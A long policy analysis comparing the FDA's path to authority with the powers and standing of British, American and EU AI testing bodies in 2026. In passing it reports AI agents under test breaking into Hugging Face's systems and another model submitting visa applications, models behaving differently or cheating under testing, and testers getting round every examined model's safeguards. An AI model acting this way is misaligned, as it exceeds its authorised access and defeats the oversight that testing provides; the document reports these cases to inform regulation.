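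Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and Makary's deputy for food, took over temporarily. In August the White House nominated Heidi Overton, one of its policy advisers, but withdrew her name in November on the eve of a Senate committee vote. *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA* (Lupkin, 2026) reports that senators opposed to abortion had wanted reassurances about mail-order access to the abortion pill mifepristone before they would confirm her. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner, told Lupkin that staff cuts, unfilled posts and political interference had left the agency in poor shape.

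BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down* credits Diamantas with helping to restore order after a year of chaos, but he resigned effective 4 December. According to Hindustan Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner*, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chose Brenner to replace him. She had briefly led the agency in early 2025.

### What the surveys measure

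The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, regularly asks American adults how confident they are that the FDA gives the public trustworthy information about public health. Its detailed results, in *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026), show a clear fall:

| Survey | Very or somewhat confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|
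| June 2023 | 76% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 73% | 23% |
| February 2025 | 67% | 18% |
| August 2025 | 63% | 13% |
| February 2026 | 62% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 59% | 11% |

Nearly half of the fall since September 2024 had happened by February 10, 2025, when interviewing for that month's survey ended, before Makary arrived or the mass firings began. People were probably reacting to the new president and his choice of Health Secretary rather than to anything the FDA had done. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in August 2025 that confidence in the federal health agencies had stayed about the same among Republicans and independents, so most of the decline was among Democrats.

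The centre asks about public health information, which is not quite the same as judging drugs, and people also distinguish between the agencies' staff and their leaders. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67 per cent of adults had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, against 43 per cent for the agencies' leaders. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's poll *One Year In* (2026) similarly found that 55 per cent disapproved of what the federal health agencies had done over the past year, and 68 per cent thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced their recommendations too much.

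### Legal power held, effective power fell

The FDA kept its statutory authority over new drugs through all this. A company still could not sell a new drug without approval, even if it had little respect for the reviewers. Makary had asked Congress for some changes, such as a quicker route to first trials in people, but these were still proposals when he left.

The FDA's effective power fell, most clearly in relation to the White House. The e-cigarette decision suggests that the agency could no longer count on politicians to leave such judgements to it. Its influence over companies probably weakened too. A company will design a trial lasting several years around the FDA's advice only if it expects the agency to want the same evidence at the end. The Moderna reversal gave companies reason to doubt that, although there is no good measure yet of whether they have changed how they plan research.

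The order of events does not fit the reputation account well. About two-thirds of adults still had confidence in the FDA when the firings began, and confidence fell further afterwards. Political intervention seems to have damaged the agency's reputation at least as much as a poor reputation led to the intervention. The cost-cutters were also firing staff across the government, so the FDA did not lose staff because of its own record.

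Supporters of Carpenter could answer that confidence among Republicans mattered more than the national average. Republicans had less confidence in the health agencies than Democrats did even before 2025, so a Republican administration risked less by overruling the FDA. This fits Carpenter's view that an autonomous agency needs support from people who otherwise disagree. But a president determined to control the whole executive branch might also have overruled an agency that Republicans admired.

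The FDA's intact legal power may even have made interference more attractive. The White House pressured Makary because the e-cigarettes could not legally be sold without the agency's authorisation. The White House could more easily have ignored an agency that could only publish advice, and would have had less reason to take control of its decisions.

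## What powers and standing do government AI testing bodies have now?

The FDA kept its veto over new drugs in 2026 while public confidence in it fell. By contrast, the Prime Minister quotes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to Parliament and leading developers let it examine their models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its American counterpart can't either. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can force a model off the market and fine the maker, but developers do not need its approval to launch.

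### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. No statute defines its powers. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on the website where it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

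Developers give the institute access to their models by agreement. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received major American models before their release. This followed work with the developers and the US government, according to the British government's announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute had evidently lost some of its access, and Britain needed US cooperation to get it back.

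The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that month not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to make them comply. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that the government's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The institute is well funded for a body with no legal powers. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October.

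AISI has used its access to publish technical findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models, and AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it examined. It has also released its testing software for others to use.

### The American centre

The American body has had three names in about three years. The Commerce Department created it under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

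Its purpose changed along with its name. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that the department presented the 2025 version as a break with "censorship and regulations" that officials had justified on grounds of national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre is supposed to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The first aim listed for the centre in a NIST presentation (2026) is to support the spread of AI through the American economy. A body that promotes an industry can still test its products honestly, but in Carpenter's terms, people would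 have more reason to doubt whose interests it serves.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's listed tasks do not include stopping or delaying a model's release. It tests American models under voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after release. Earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to suit the new administration.

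In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials had settled the details of the cybersecurity tests by 3 August, but Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how it would report the results. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

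The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. It still publishes other work, and NIST has since announced its advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models.

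### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its powers from the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 it had held these powers for four months. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

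The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

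The Commission's enforcement powers work in stages:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- It can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
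- It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas the American law of 1906 limited the fine for a first offence to $200. The Commission can also act without first persuading a court, although the developer can appeal to the EU's judges.

The AI Act's notification rule has no waiting period like the one in the American drug law of 1938, so a developer can notify the Commission and release the model the same day. The Act is closer to the 1906 system, in which regulators acted after a drug was on sale, but it has much larger penalties and gives regulators better access to evidence.

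The AI Office has a smaller technical record than AISI. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but many were lawyers and policy specialists. Its best-known product is a code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted to show developers how to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The signatures are some evidence of effective power, since the companies accepted the code a year before the Commission could fine anyone, although they knew the fines were coming.

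### Compared with the FDA of 1933

The FDA of 1933 had no veto over drugs either, which makes it a fairer comparison than the modern agency.

| | FDA, 1933 | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The 1906 Act | No statute of its own | Department and presidential orders | The AI Act |
| Access to the product | Samples of drugs on sale | By agreement before release | By agreement before release | A right to documents and, in some cases, to the model |
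| Resources | 239 field inspectors and chemists (1937) | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more promised | About $10 million a year | More than 125 staff (2025) |
| Public record | Court judgments, laboratory work and public warnings | Model tests, software and research | Model tests until 2026, and guidance | Guidance and a code of practice |
| Power to delay a release | None over drugs | None | None | No approval or waiting period |
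| Power after release | Seizure and prosecution through the courts | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines |

By 1933, the FDA and its predecessor bureau had carried out inspections, seizures and prosecutions for a quarter-century. Even the cases it lost, such as the one against Banbar, showed officials which products the law could not stop and provided exhibits for the "Chamber of Horrors". Companies, judges and legislators had also seen how the agency behaved when a company fought back.

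An AI testing body that works by invitation builds a technical record but no enforcement record. AISI can show that a safeguard fails, but the developer has usually broken no law by releasing the model anyway. Nobody can tell from its work so far whether it would treat large and small companies alike, or stand by a finding that cost a company billions. It also has no lost cases it could use to show legislators what is missing from the law.

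The FDA was already testing food dyes and penicillin when Congress gave it authority over them, so the contrast is not absolute. An agency can gain legal powers through good technical work, without prosecutions, though the powers in these cases were narrow.

Testing bodies don't need a developer's cooperation to examine a model that the developer has published for anyone to download, just as an FDA chemist could analyse anything on sale. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, both Chinese models. These tests are poor evidence of CAISI's independence, though, since an American agency takes little political risk by criticising a Chinese product.

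### Can AI models go through an approval system?

AI testing bodies lack the FDA's veto partly because legislators have not offered it, and it is also unclear whether a veto would work. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and suggested in 2024 that AI might not meet them yet. They expected this to change as regulators learned, and it partly has.

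A drug is a particular molecule, so officials can say what they have approved and pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is harder to define. Developers can alter its behaviour with further training, and its abilities also depend on the software around it, which may let it browse the web or run programs. Each change to the model or that software might create a new product.

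European regulators now have a rough answer. The AI Act uses a threshold to identify the models that matter most. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Officials can apply this rule, but AI meets the condition only in part, because the rule measures computing power rather than danger, and someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third.

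**Identifiable firms.** AI comes closest to drugs in having developers that a regulator can identify. Only six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. Carpenter and Ezell expected rising training costs to keep the number of leading developers small, and so far they have been right about the most advanced models. They also warned that the firms using a model may differ from the firm that made it. Once a company publishes a model for download, as DeepSeek does, a regulator knows who made it but can't list everyone running an altered copy.

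Drug reviewers know that many drugs can damage the liver. They can define the injury, count how often it occurs in a trial and estimate how often it will occur in practice. Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of similar established indicators for catastrophic AI risks was perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style regulation of AI.

Testers now have better tools, but these mostly measure what a model knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. The questions concern work with both good and bad uses, such as a process that can make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models often answered even when they recognised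 that a question could be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem is useful to a regulator because it shows that the safeguards discriminate poorly. But it doesn't give the probability that a beginner with access to the model would succeed in making a weapon, the figure that corresponds to a drug's rate of liver damage. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

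A model may also behave differently during testing, because training may teach it to behave well under test conditions, whereas a toxic drug does not become safer during a trial. The American centre has published research on models that cheat in tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Carpenter and Ezell also compare attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour with stress tests of banks. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not consider a large enough fall in house prices.

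This condition is far from met, but the FDA's history suggests that it need not be fully met at the start. The 1938 Act left officials to decide what counted as an adequate test, and they raised the standard as the science improved. But they could do this partly because drugs injured only the people who took them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience is a bad plan for the most catastrophic AI risks, because the world might not recover from the first mistake.

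A drug company cannot easily hide its work, because to test a drug on people it needs the FDA's permission and the help of hospitals, doctors and patients. AI developers can do most of their testing in private. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that training a leading model takes huge data centres, so a government could detect it through the companies that supply the computing power. The EU's notification rule also relies partly on this need for computing power, although developers, not their suppliers, do the reporting.

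An approval system would also have to cover training and testing, as well as release. In the security incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, some models broke into outside computer systems while their developers were still training or testing them. A regulator that judged only finished products would have reviewed these models too late. The FDA faced a similar problem with Merrell's thalidomide trial, and it responded with rules for the trials themselves. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, the stage at which some of the recent harm occurred.

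**Enforceability.** Only the EU can punish a developer that refuses to cooperate, and it gained that power recently. Enforcement also takes staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while the AI bodies have tiny staffs by comparison. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to comply once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. One study of new drugs it approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had completed only 31 per cent of the follow-up studies they had promised.

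AI models also cross borders more easily than drugs. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs, since a dangerous model developed under lax rules could do damage everywhere. European drug regulation eventually moved towards the stricter American standard. A similar convergence is less likely for AI because the United States has told its testing body to resist foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

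### Who trusts the testing bodies?

Developers advertise the work of AISI and the American centre in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, published in July 2025, described attacks that AISI had found on the product's safeguards. Such mentions are good evidence of a technical reputation, because a test by a body thought incompetent would not reassure anybody. They are weaker evidence of independence, because the company writes the card and decides how to describe the findings.

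OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to AP. Like the aircraft makers of the 1920s, AI companies may want a government body to reassure their customers and investors. They may also prefer a helpful laboratory to a regulator. None of the agreements that CDO Magazine describes commits a company to wait for the centre's consent. In 1963, British drug companies promised to wait for the consent of a committee that also had no legal power.

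Among politicians, AISI's standing is highest in its own government. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read from its letter to a committee of MPs. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute warned that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, but stressed the uncertainty. Burnham cited this warning to argue for an international agreement, and offered other countries the institute's expertise. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but did not announce that they would have to accept it.

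The American centre's standing in Congress is harder to judge. Members have complained that it has stopped publishing reports, so they must think the reports are worth having. But its budget is small for a country that is home to most leading developers, and the White House has become more closely involved in its work. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

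Press coverage of AISI is mostly respectful, and AP notes its reputation as a world leader in the field. But Taylor (2026) asks in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in Parliament's *The House* magazine, whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. She credits it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments and describes its position as delicate. Coverage of the American centre has been more critical, with headlines about its independence and the hidden testing framework.

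Researchers and policy experts mostly criticise these bodies' powers or independence, not their technical skill. In Britain, Polo objected that developers had no obligations. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone, without evidence they can verify. The same standard could apply to a government tester. The FDA earned much of its authority over decades by making companies produce evidence that other scientists recognised. A centre that keeps its results secret gives outsiders little reason to trust it.

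### The problem of testing by invitation

A testing body that needs a developer's permission has a reason to avoid offending that developer. If the body publishes a damaging report, the company may give it less access next time, or give the next model to a friendlier tester. Even if the body never softens a finding, outsiders can't be sure of that. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers already have reasons to limit what they share about their models. Testers can also miss problems if they see only a model's answers, and not how it works or how the company trained it.

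Critics of the American centre told AP that its findings could be altered or toned down out of deference to the technology industry. Its move closer to the White House adds a second source of pressure, though others argued that the move might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be true, since political backing can encourage companies to cooperate while reducing public trust in the results.

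In the 1950s, the FDA also relied on companies for nearly all its evidence, but it could hold up a new drug, so a company that withheld evidence mainly hurt itself. An AI developer that withholds a model from AISI can still release it.

The EU's powers could resolve this difficulty. A developer that refuses the Commission access for an evaluation risks a fine, so the AI Office can examine a company that dislikes its findings. It could also appoint outside experts and rely on their technical reputation, as the FDA did with the National Academy of Sciences. But the Commission's legal right to inspect models covers those of American companies, and the US government has told its own testing body to oppose burdensome foreign rules. It is not yet clear how far the Commission will press that right against a leading American developer.

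## Must an AI testing body earn credibility before an incident can empower it?

The British and American testing bodies cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model, and a serious incident is the likeliest reason for a legislature to change that. People who say that these bodies should earn trust first may mean one of three things:

- Credibility is necessary. An incident will bring no legal power to a body that people do not already trust.
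- Credibility affects how much power a body gets, and whether legislators choose that body or another one.
- Credibility is unnecessary. Legislators can create a body after the incident, and it can earn a reputation later.

If an AI testing body needs credibility before an incident can empower it, its government should protect its reputation above almost everything else. Otherwise, the staff would do better to prepare a bill and wait for an incident.

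### What the drug laws suggest

A regulator does not strictly need credibility before it gains power. Congress let regulators with no track record license vaccines in 1902 and aircraft in 1926. Canada's drug agency had allowed thalidomide on sale, yet by 1963 it had powers much like the FDA's.

Reform after a disaster can be slow without a credible agency already in place, as it was in Britain and West Germany after thalidomide, though part of their delay came from having too few scientists to review applications. A testing body can have trained staff, working tests and a draft bill without being widely admired, and these may matter more than its reputation in the months after a disaster.

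The claim that credibility affects how much power a body gets fits the history of drug regulation best, though the evidence is thin. The main evidence is that Congress gave the FDA authority over prescription drug advertising in 1962, after the House had kept drug advertising out of its control in 1938. Senator Kefauver's hearings may explain that change just as well as Frances Kelsey's fame.

### Before and after July 2026

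In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, noted in early August that more such hacks were emerging. In a later case, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

Some of the official response was already under way. In the first week of June, President Trump ordered the voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill the same week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal. The draft would have required audits of four leading developers twice a year and frozen the states' own laws on AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes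 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements. The idea of compulsory audits cannot have come from the incidents, since it was already in the June draft, but the incidents may have won it support. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had endorsed mandatory outside reviews, though it had wanted some kind of federal law since June.

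The White House accord of 29 September followed the incidents and closely matches what went wrong. The six companies promised controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, including during training. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees both. Crowell & Moring point out that the accord does not call for immediate legislation and only suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

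On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them runs the American testing centre.

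The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and that the Pentagon official will build a system for companies to report them. The meeting did not discuss new laws, but according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report breaches.

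| Measure | Date in 2026 | Who gets a role | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on testing models | Early June | Federal testers, by agreement | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Audit rule drafted in June, bill proposed 23 July | Independent auditors | Bill |
| White House accord | 29 September | Auditors hired by the companies | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Senior officials | Preparing a report |
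| Senator Cantwell's framework | 7 October | NIST, government testers and auditors | Proposal |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Bill |

States have gone further. Crowell & Moring say that the breaches helped prompt a wave of state laws, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. But the trend predates the breaches, since California had already passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covers incident reporting, in 2025.

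In Britain the AI Security Institute gained money and political attention, but the government's October plans gave it no new regulatory power.

### Why the American centre was passed over

The two proposals closest to a federal testing regime treat the American centre differently. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the Commerce Department would write the regulations, so its testing centre might get some of the work. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan is not yet a bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says NIST, the centre's parent, would set safety standards, while government and independent experts would test models continuously.

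The choice of the NSA fits the claim that credibility affects who gets power. The NSA is an old agency with a strong technical reputation, whereas the centre had lost two directors in a few months and had stopped publishing its reports on particular models. But Gottheimer's stated argument was about capacity. He said outside testing organisations lacked the staff and security clearances to replace a government review.

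The White House's decision is weaker evidence, because an administration with little use for a strong regulator might have passed over even a much better-regarded centre. Trump's June order states that the voluntary scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The Justice Department set up its own task force in the autumn, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that the task force's duties include advising on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

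Bodies that already had legal powers could respond at once. According to Crowell & Moring, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees are investigating AI companies more aggressively. Similarly, in August 1962 the FDA proposed rules for drug trials under a power it had held since 1938.

It is too early to say what Congress will do. Congress took eight months to pass a law after the elixir deaths and eleven after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, and by early December only five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that leading Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee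 on AI. Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could return as its chair.

It is unclear whether voters in the election wanted AI testing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

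### Power first, reputation later

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers before the office had much of a record and before any AI disaster. The Commission can now demand documents and fine developers, so officials could respond to a serious incident in Europe without waiting for a new law. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, so the office should learn about smaller failures before a large one.

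The FDA followed a version of this sequence, since Kelsey earned her fame by using a power that Congress had granted in 1938. An AI testing body that works by invitation may never get the chance to make a decision like hers.

But the powers help only if officials use them. The FDA barely used its authority over drug trials for more than two decades. The AI Office could do the same if the Commission wanted to avoid a quarrel with the American government, and it would then lack a good record and be unable to blame a lack of authority. Early failure also does more damage to a body with real power, as the Interior Department's Reclamation Service found when Congress put its projects under outside review.

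The European route may also depend partly on existing trust in the Commission, which had enforced competition law against large companies for decades before it took on AI. A more practical difficulty is that a testing body needs legislators to choose this route, and those in London and Washington have so far declined.

### Should there be an approval regime at all?

An incident could give a testing body power without giving it a veto over releases. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering whether to require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then distanced the administration from the idea.

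*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control essay replying to Hassett, argues against approval mainly on the grounds that delay kills people. The FDA first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this type of drug caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying an AI model could do more harm because people would use the model in every part of the economy.

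The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model typically stays current. This is misleading, since most of those years go on discovery and trials, not on the regulator's review. Gottheimer's bill would allow a 30-day review and one 30-day extension. Those 60 days are between an eighth and a fifth of the time a model stays current, which is a real delay but a much smaller one than the comparison suggests. Critics could fairly reply that reviews tend to overrun short deadlines. Under the 1938 Act, FDA reviewers got round a 60-day limit by telling companies that their applications were incomplete.

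The essay also raises objections about competition and free speech. Large companies can afford lawyers and delays, while start-ups and university laboratories often can't. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by setting lighter duties for smaller developers. The voluntary system can also favour large companies. In August the White House showed its testing framework only to a select group of companies, and Nolan reports that smaller ones were unhappy. On free speech, the essay argues that AI models produce speech, so a rule requiring approval would be unconstitutional censorship in advance. That objection would be strong against a regulator that judged a model's political opinions, but it is weaker against one that tested whether a model could hack into a power station.

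Another objection is that other countries would not wait. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, told CNBC that America had no "magical kill switch" that would also stop its adversaries.

The case for approval starts with how weak the alternatives are. Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor, who reports to its own board. A company that fears a competitor will also be tempted to release a model early, and a rule that binds every developer reduces that pressure. Kupor himself said the government should not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work.

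A veto also changes how companies behave long before the regulator uses it. Carpenter and Ezell explain that firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator demands more evidence than they would ask of themselves. A drug company with new products on the way has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA even when its existing drugs are profitable. AI developers keep releasing new models, so the same should apply to them. Carpenter and Ezell do not argue that approval is the best policy for drugs or for AI.

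Much of the disagreement is about how many incidents a review would prevent. Suppose developers release ten powerful models a year, and delaying each one for review does 1 unit of harm to society, or 10 units a year. Suppose also that a major incident does 200 units of harm and has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, for an average of 40 units a year. The review breaks even if it prevents a quarter of major incidents. If it prevents only a tenth, it avoids 4 units of harm and causes 10. Critics who think the tests are poor can therefore oppose approval even if they accept that the risks are serious.

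Even good tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

There are options between a full veto and no power at all. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the work with Ezell, Carpenter (2024) suggests that governments could try parts of the FDA's system without adopting all of it. Under Gottheimer's bill, for example, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, much as drug companies could between 1938 and 1962.

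Another option would leave the government's testers with a smaller role. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. American stockbrokers have a similar body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI industry body could start quickly and hire experts at industry salaries, but the developers would write their own rules. It might also face challenges under competition law, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

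### How much time is there?

The FDA and its predecessor bureau enforced the food and drug law for more than thirty years before Congress let them hold up a new drug. An AI testing body may not have that long. If the chance of a major incident were 20 per cent each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one would be 67 per cent over five years (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89 per cent over ten.

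| Chance of a major incident each year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

These yearly figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the true one. It may also be rising as models improve.

What the calculation means depends on which claim about credibility is right. If full credibility is necessary, a body that needs ten years to earn it has only an 11 per cent chance of being ready when the first incident happens. If credibility instead affects how much power the body gets, partial progress counts. The same body, progressing steadily, would on average have done about 45 per cent of the work by the first incident, counting the whole of the year it happens. If credibility is unnecessary, the date of the incident matters only because officials need a bill and a competent staff ready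 by then.

A testing body may also get another chance after an early incident. If the risk of a major incident is 20 per cent a year, the chance of another within five years of the first is 67 per cent. The bills of 1933 to 1936 failed, yet the work on them helped Congress act quickly in 1938. A testing body that gains nothing from the incidents of 2026 may still be better placed for the next one.

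This reassurance holds only if countries can recover from the first incident and learn from it. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning by experiment, and note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. But they warn that the most severe AI risks could create "conditions from which it is hard to escape". The elixir killed about 100 people, and Congress then fixed the law. A pandemic started with a model's help could kill far more people before any legislature met, and stronger rules would not undo that harm.

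Carpenter and Ezell also cite the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's name for the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. Legislators who wrote a law around the 2026 incidents would probably concentrate on break-ins and neglect biological weapons. Giving officials some authority before the worst happens would avoid this. Carpenter adds in a 2024 draft that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make an early mistake less harmful. This doesn't mean the strictest rule is best, and Carpenter and Ezell deny that a horrifying scenario is enough to justify one.

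### What a testing body can do beforehand

The easiest way for a testing body to prepare is to publish its methods and results, including results that embarrass a company or the body's own government. It should also say when a developer refused it access or released a model despite a warning. The FDA's "Chamber of Horrors" was effective because it showed legislators particular products that officials could not stop. A list of known AI faults that no law required anyone to fix would have the same effect. The testing body can withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can usually disclose that a fault exists and how the company responded.

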